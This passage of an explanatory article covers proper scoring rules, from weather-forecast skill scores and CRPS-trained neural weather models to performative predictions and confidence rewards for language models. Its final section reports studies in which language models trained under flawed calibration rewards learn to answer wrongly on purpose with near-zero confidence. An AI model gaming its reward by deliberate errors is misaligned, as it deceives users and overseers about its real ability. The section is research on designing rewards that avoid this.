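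The best r was largest under the logarithmic score because on some days the five members nearly coincided but were wrong. Suppose the members have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the observation is 3 millibars from their mean. Raising r from 1.62 to 2.41 improves the logarithmic score on that day by about 3.4, but worsens it by only 0.4 on a day with the same spread and a perfect ensemble mean, so one such miss outweighs about eight direct hits. Under the CRPS, it outweighs little more than two, because the penalty for large misses grows only in proportion to the distance. Gneiting and Raftery recommended the CRPS as an attractive alternative for this reason.

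As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, even infinitely many observations would not settle such disagreements, so the choice of score should depend on which errors matter in the application.

### Skill scores

The pressure study compared all values of r on the same records. Comparisons between places or seasons are harder, because some weather is easier to predict. Meteorologists therefore often use a skill score,

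(forecaster's score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score),

where each score is an average over the same occasions and the reference is usually a forecast based on the historical climate. A perfect forecaster gets 1 and the reference gets 0.

Skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the denominator depends on the outcome. Suppose a client applies the formula to a single day, using the Brier score and a reference forecast of 0.2 for rain. The reference forecast's penalty is 1.28 if it rains and 0.08 if it stays dry. Dividing by these penalties makes an error on a dry day count 16 times as much as the same error on a wet day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 then maximizes her expected skill by reporting about 0.13, which gives an expected skill of 0.05, compared with −2.77 if she reports 0.7.

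Over many days, a single outcome barely changes the denominator of the skill score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery thought similar arguments might apply to other skill scores, but they rejected a 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is exactly proper.

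### Fitting models by their scores

Choosing r by its average score is a method of statistical estimation. Given a family of distributions P_θ and observations x₁, …, xₙ, the statistician picks the θ that maximizes

(S(P_θ, x₁) + … + S(P_θ, xₙ))/n.

If the data come from a member of the family and S is strictly proper, the expected score is highest at the true θ, and under suitable conditions the estimate approaches it as n grows. With the logarithmic score, the method is maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting statistical models. Statisticians can use other scores to suit the fit to the task. In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and two colleagues used the CRPS to fit a regression model for weather forecasts, and found that this could predict better than maximum likelihood.

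The same method works when the forecast depends on other information, such as today's weather. Waghmare and Ziegel compare it with least squares, which recovers the average outcome given that information, whereas optimizing a strictly proper score recovers the whole distribution. This difference became important in weather forecasting, where the first generation of neural networks learned by minimizing squared error. Squared error rewards only getting the mean right, as the energy score does at β = 2. If a storm might take either of two tracks, the best forecast under squared error is a blurred average of them. As a result, the forecast maps became too smooth, and ensembles of these networks had too little spread.

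### A weather model trained on the CRPS

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained a neural network with the CRPS instead. Given the state of the atmosphere, the network predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Random noise fed into the network makes each run different. In training, the high-resolution version produces two forecasts from the same starting state with independent noise. The training program then computes their CRPS against the recorded weather for each variable at each point on the globe, and adjusts the network's 229 million parameters to reduce the penalty.

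With only two members, the ordinary CRPS would strongly favor too little spread. But with the fair version, if one of the two members equals the observation exactly, the other can take any value without changing the penalty. The numerical rounding that speeds up training makes exact matches more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore used an "almost fair" CRPS, 95% fair and 5% ordinary. For the ensemble of 1 and 3 with outcome 2, the almost fair CRPS gives a penalty of 0.025.

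For most upper-air variables, the network's 50-member forecasts were 5–20% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. A model trained on the CRPS has an advantage when the CRPS is also the test, but the squared error of the ensemble mean was lower too. Results were worse at high altitudes, to which the training gave less weight.

ECMWF put the system into operation on July 1, 2025, as AIFS ENS, with 51 members. ECMWF (2025) announced gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, including for surface temperature. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, put the largest improvement at 25%, but found the physics-based ensemble better for wind speed 10 meters above the ground. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that ECMWF's neural-network forecasts, both single and ensemble, typically reduced errors by 5–15% several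 days ahead. Rainfall forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to gaining half a day to a day of lead time. The networks also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but underestimated their strength.

Unlike the Washington ensemble, AIFS ENS has too much spread for many upper-air variables. Lang and Magnusson suspect that the starting conditions are the cause. In operation, the members start from slightly different states, and ECMWF designed those differences for the less accurate physics-based model. The members all started from the same state during training, so the network was never scored by the CRPS with those differences included.

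Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA have also adopted CRPS training. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares DeepMind's FGN model with its predecessor, GenCast, a diffusion model that produces forecasts by gradually removing noise. FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, with an average improvement of 6.5% and a maximum of 18%.

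Such gains may also come from sources other than the training score. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) reached state-of-the-art accuracy with the same basic network design under three training methods, only one of which used the CRPS. CRPS-trained models are clearly faster than diffusion models, because they run the network once per forecast step instead of many times.

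### What a point-by-point score misses

Adding up the CRPS over every point on a map gives a proper score for the whole map, but not a strictly proper one, because the sum depends only on the forecast distribution at each point and not on how the points vary together. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, warn that an ensemble of physically impossible maps can achieve the best score. For their NVIDIA model, they add a second CRPS term, computed on the waves of different lengths that make up each map.

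Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, used sine waves to demonstrate the problem. The "weather" was a wave of fixed wavelength and amplitude but random position, and each forecast consisted of eight such waves. At any single point, waves of every length have the same distribution of values, so the point-by-point CRPS over 4,000 repetitions was the same for forecasts with the wrong wavelength as for those with the right one. They then split each wave into smooth and fine components and added up the CRPS of each component. This multi-scale score was best at the correct wavelength.

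They also trained two versions of ECMWF's network, with and without the multi-scale score, and ran eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019. The two versions had almost identical CRPS, but the multi-scale version produced more realistic maps, with less spurious fine detail. ECMWF adopted the multi-scale score in the second version of AIFS ENS, which went into operation on May 12, 2026. According to Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, the score replaced an earlier fix. At each step the network predicts a change in the weather, and the first version of AIFS ENS removed fine detail from the previous state before adding that change.

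The multi-scale score is still not strictly proper for whole maps, because it depends only on the distribution of each component at each point. The energy score is strictly proper when applied to the map as one long vector, so any ensemble distribution with the wrong joint pattern has a lower expected score than the true distribution.

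## Later work on the theorem and on the conditions for honest reports

The 2007 theorem gives a test for whether a regular scoring rule is proper, but it does not establish whether a given convex function G has a corresponding regular rule. Such a rule requires G to have a tangent at every permitted forecast, and at some forecasts the only tangent may be vertical. McCarthy asserted in 1956 that any convex function would serve, and remarked only that "the derivative has to be taken in a suitable generalized sense".

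Waggoner precisely defined generalized subgradients for finitely many outcomes, allowing slopes to be infinite in some directions. A plane separates the directions with slope +∞ from those with slope −∞. Directions within the plane are divided in the same way, with one dimension fewer each time, until only ordinary finite slopes remain. Waggoner proved that a convex function with finite values on the forecasts has a generalized subgradient at each forecast.

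If every list of probabilities is a permitted forecast, any choice of these subgradients gives a regular and proper rule. Each reward is the height of a tangent at a corner. The tangent can't rise above G there, and G is finite, so no reward is plus infinity. G may be discontinuous. For example, it could be 0 for every probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1, and 1 at both ends. The resulting rule gives a reward of 0 for any uncertain forecast, 1 for a correct certain forecast and minus infinity for a wrong one. It is proper but not strictly proper.

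When the permitted forecasts are restricted, some convex functions no longer give a regular scoring rule. Suppose the client accepts only forecasts between 0.2 and 0.8, and rescales the G of the logarithmic score to fit that range, so that its graph becomes vertical at 0.2. The tangent there gives plus infinity on a dry day and minus infinity on a wet one, so this G has no regular rule. The Brier function on the same range gives a rule if she uses its ordinary slopes, but the rule fails if she picks the vertical line that also touches the end of the graph at 0.2. Waggoner's condition is that, at each permitted forecast, G must have at least one subgradient that produces no reward of plus infinity.

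### Infinite dimensions and other truthful reports

Ovcharov (2015), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules*, used the homogeneous framework of Hendrickson and Buehler to analyze a further difficulty with forecasts of continuous quantities. At a boundary point of its domain, a convex function has either no subgradient or infinitely many. With finitely many outcomes, the boundary consists of the forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. In many natural spaces of probability densities, however, every forecast is a boundary point, because an arbitrarily small change can make a density negative somewhere.

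Ovcharov replaced the missing interior with a weaker notion, the quasi-interior, and considered only subgradients with a finite average under every permitted forecast. With these changes, G can again determine exactly one proper score, as it does for the logarithmic and quadratic scores. The G of the logarithmic score has no ordinary derivative on such a space, but it has slopes in enough directions to determine the score. The G of the quadratic score extends to functions that take negative values, where the standard results on tangents apply.

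Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash extended the theorem in 2014 to sets of forecasts that are not convex, and to truthful reports of other private information. Their argument requires only that the payoff be linear in what the person privately knows. In an auction, a bidder's expected payoff is linear in her value for the item, because it equals that value times her chance of winning, minus her expected payment. If the highest rival bid is 10 and the winner pays that amount, a truthful bidder with value v gets the larger of v − 10 and 0. This payoff is a convex function of v, and its slope is her chance of winning, which is 0 when v is below 10 and 1 when v is above 10.

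### Forecasters who dislike risk

A proper scoring rule encourages honest reports from a forecaster who cares only about her average reward, but many people would accept a lower average to reduce their risk. Suppose a forecaster gets utility −exp(−s) from a payment s, so that she minds a loss more than she values an equal gain, and the client pays her the two-outcome Brier score. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, her best report is about 0.605. That report pays −0.31 on a wet day and −0.73 on a dry one, while an honest report would pay −0.18 and −0.98. She gives up about 0.02 on average to almost halve the gap between the two payments.

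A client who knows the forecaster's utility function can correct for this. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston noted that she can take a proper rule, treat its scores as utilities and pay the amounts of money that produce them. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the resulting characterization for the utility −exp(−θs), where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. With finitely many outcomes, a rule is proper for such a forecaster exactly when

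S(p, i) = −(1/θ) log Tₚ(i).

Here H is a positive concave function, which is a convex function turned upside down. Tₚ is a line or plane that touches H at p and never falls below it, and Tₚ(i) is its height at the corner where outcome i is certain. With θ = 1 and H(p) = 1 + 2p(1 − p), the forecaster is paid −log(1 + 2(1 − p)²) on a wet day and −log(1 + 2p²) on a dry one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 now does best to report 0.7.

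A client who doesn't know θ needs a rule that is proper for every θ. Liu and Saona proved that, for two outcomes, only two kinds of rule qualify. Apart from some freedom to penalize false claims of certainty, one kind gives the same score whatever the report, and the other is a rescaled zero-one score, which reveals only which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely.

Liu and Saona also studied McCarthy's second aim, a payment that makes the forecaster do her research. In their model, all payments lie between 0 and 1, and the forecaster can buy a signal at a cost unknown to the client. For two outcomes, an H made of two straight lines that meet at the forecaster's prior belief can give her the strongest incentive to buy. Such a rule pays the same for all reports on one side of the prior, so she has a reason to do the research but no strict reason to report the exact result.

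### A lottery-based remedy and its test on people

Another remedy requires no knowledge of the utility function. The client fixes a prize and lets the score determine the chance of winning it. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should report honestly, however much she dislikes risk. Hossain and Okui proposed a quadratic version, the binarized scoring rule, in 2013, and it quickly became economists' preferred method.

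Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether students in Pittsburgh would report probabilities honestly when a quadratic scoring rule set their chance of winning a prize. Each version of the experiment had about 60 students. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the experimenters told the students the probability of red, such as 0.8. The students then reported a probability q of red. They could win $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Since the students knew the true probability, the experimenters could recognize a false report.

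All students read that accurate reports would maximize their chance of winning. One group also saw the chances of winning for each possible report. A second group saw these chances and had a calculator that combined them into an overall chance. A third group saw no numbers about the incentives.

| Information about incentives | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the probability was not 0.5 |
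|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Chances and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives therefore made students' reports less accurate. In the group that saw only the chances, 54% of false reports for probabilities other than 0.5 lay between the true probability and 0.5, and 33% lay between the true probability and the nearer extreme. Students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

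The chances of winning may explain why students favored reports near 50%. If the true probability of red is 0.8, an honest report wins with probability 0.96 on red and 0.36 on blue, or 0.84 overall. A report of 0.7 wins with probability 0.91 on red and 0.51 on blue, or 0.83 overall. The lower report raises the chance of winning on blue by 15 percentage points and reduces the overall chance by only 1. Under any rule with a smooth G, small misreports reduce the expected score only slightly, because the expected loss grows with the square of the error. Several students wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

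Misunderstanding of the task can't explain the result, since the third group did much better at the same task. In another version, the experimenters dropped the forecasting and asked students to choose among the pairs of chances. A large majority failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance.

The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more overconfident than women. They found the same gap in confidence when they hid the numerical incentives from participants, but no gap when they displayed them. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

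### Forecasts that influence the outcome

The theorem also takes the forecaster's belief as fixed while she chooses her report. McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. This assumption is reasonable for rain, but a published forecast of a bank run may cause depositors to withdraw their money.

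*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a function f to describe how a forecast influences the event it predicts. If the forecaster announces p, the probability of the event becomes f(p). An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

Suppose that announcing a probability p of a bank run makes the actual probability f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. The only honest forecast is 0.8, which has an expected Brier score of −0.320. The forecaster's best report is 0.9, which raises the probability of a run to 0.82 and her expected score to −0.308. This forecast is wrong by 0.08, but it makes the event more predictable, and G is higher for more predictable events.

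For two outcomes and a smooth G, the tangent formula gives an expected score of G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). At the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero, so

p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p).

In the example, the error is 0.2 × 1.6/4 = 0.08. It disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there, and for the Brier score G is flat only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that an honest forecast strictly between the extremes is optimal.

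Sometimes any of several forecasts would be accurate if announced. In one of their examples, announcing a 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 chance of a bank run would make that the actual chance. The expected Brier scores are −0.18, −0.48 and −0.18 respectively, so even a forecaster who will only report honestly has a reason to announce 0.1 or 0.9 rather than 0.6.

The formula also implies that, with two outcomes, the client can reduce the error by choosing a G with a small ratio G′/G″. If G(p) = exp(Kp), the ratio is 1/K, and a large enough K makes the error as small as the client likes. But the stakes then become very uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when f has a slope of up to 1, K must be 100, and a small misreport then lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.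 With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given limit on its slope.

They also simulated 948 random linear responses with five outcomes under the quadratic score. The average Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models in which forecasts often had considerable influence on the outcome, so little can be inferred from this figure about any particular real forecast.

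A more practical solution is to change how the forecaster learns. At each step, she treats the probabilities produced by her previous forecast as fixed and reports them. Starting from 0.5 in the linear example, she would report 0.74, then 0.788, then 0.798, approaching the honest forecast of 0.8. Prediction markets have a similar effect if each trader is too small to move the price much.

### Language models that state their confidence

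A language model that answers a question and states its confidence is also forecasting an event it can influence, because it chooses the answer. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

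In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) start with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared error of the model's stated confidence. With confidence c, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance p of being right. That maximum is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

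Some proper scores fail when added to a reward for correct answers. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 0.5 probability of being correct and reports it honestly has an expected reward of 0.5 + log 0.5 ≈ −0.19. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, it gets 0.

The slope of G explains the difference. Here G(p) is the total reward that an honest model expects if its answer has a chance p of being right. A model that can choose a worse answer can lower p, and it gains by doing so if G is higher at the lower value. With the squared error, the slope is 2p, which is never negative. With the logarithmic penalty, the slope is 1 + log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative for p below about 0.27. G therefore falls from 0 at p = 0 to a minimum at about 0.27 and does not return to 0 until p is about 0.65. When p is below 0.65, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward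 than an honest attempt.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. It was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the usual reward and 0.21 with the new one. The new reward therefore also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, but the error remained large, and the model could still express high confidence in contradictory answers.

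Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn to answer wrongly when the reward favors it, a behavior they call confidence reward hacking. Because G is convex, if its slope is not negative at 0, it is not negative anywhere. A designer can therefore test a reward by checking that a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as stated confidence approaches zero. The squared-error reward passes because both earn 0. If the designer doubles the penalty, the correct answer earns −1 and the reward fails the test. Deliberate errors then earn more than honest attempts when p is below 0.5.

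The table gives the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters after training on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

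The proportional loss was greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Results on other data were less orderly. The doubled penalty had almost no effect on one set of mathematics problems, but on another set both faulty rewards drove accuracy to almost zero, even on easy problems that the model otherwise solved 53% of the time. The incentive alone can't explain such a complete collapse, because a model should still attempt any problem it has a good enough chance of solving. Reducing the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its size removed the problem in practice, since the slope of G is then negative only for p below about 0.005.

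Tan and colleagues also describe all smooth safe rewards in a way that resembles Schervish's clients. Suppose a quiz gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Averaging the scores from such quizzes over many thresholds t, with any nonnegative weights, gives a safe reward. The weight 2(1 − t) gives the squared-error reward. Every other smooth safe reward is such an average plus one constant for correct answers and another for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second.

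Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give several distinct answers to a question, such as a list of possible diagnoses, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If the model gives K answers and reports its confidences honestly, an answer with probability p of being correct contributes p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. This contribution rises with p, so the model still gains nothing by including a deliberately wrong answer.

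On medical cases with three diagnoses each, 77% of the new model's diagnoses were correct, compared with 65% for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer and its confidence. The new model also used 510 tokens (words or parts of words) per case instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. There was no such trade-off on programming tasks, where the new model's first program was correct 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the single-answer model.
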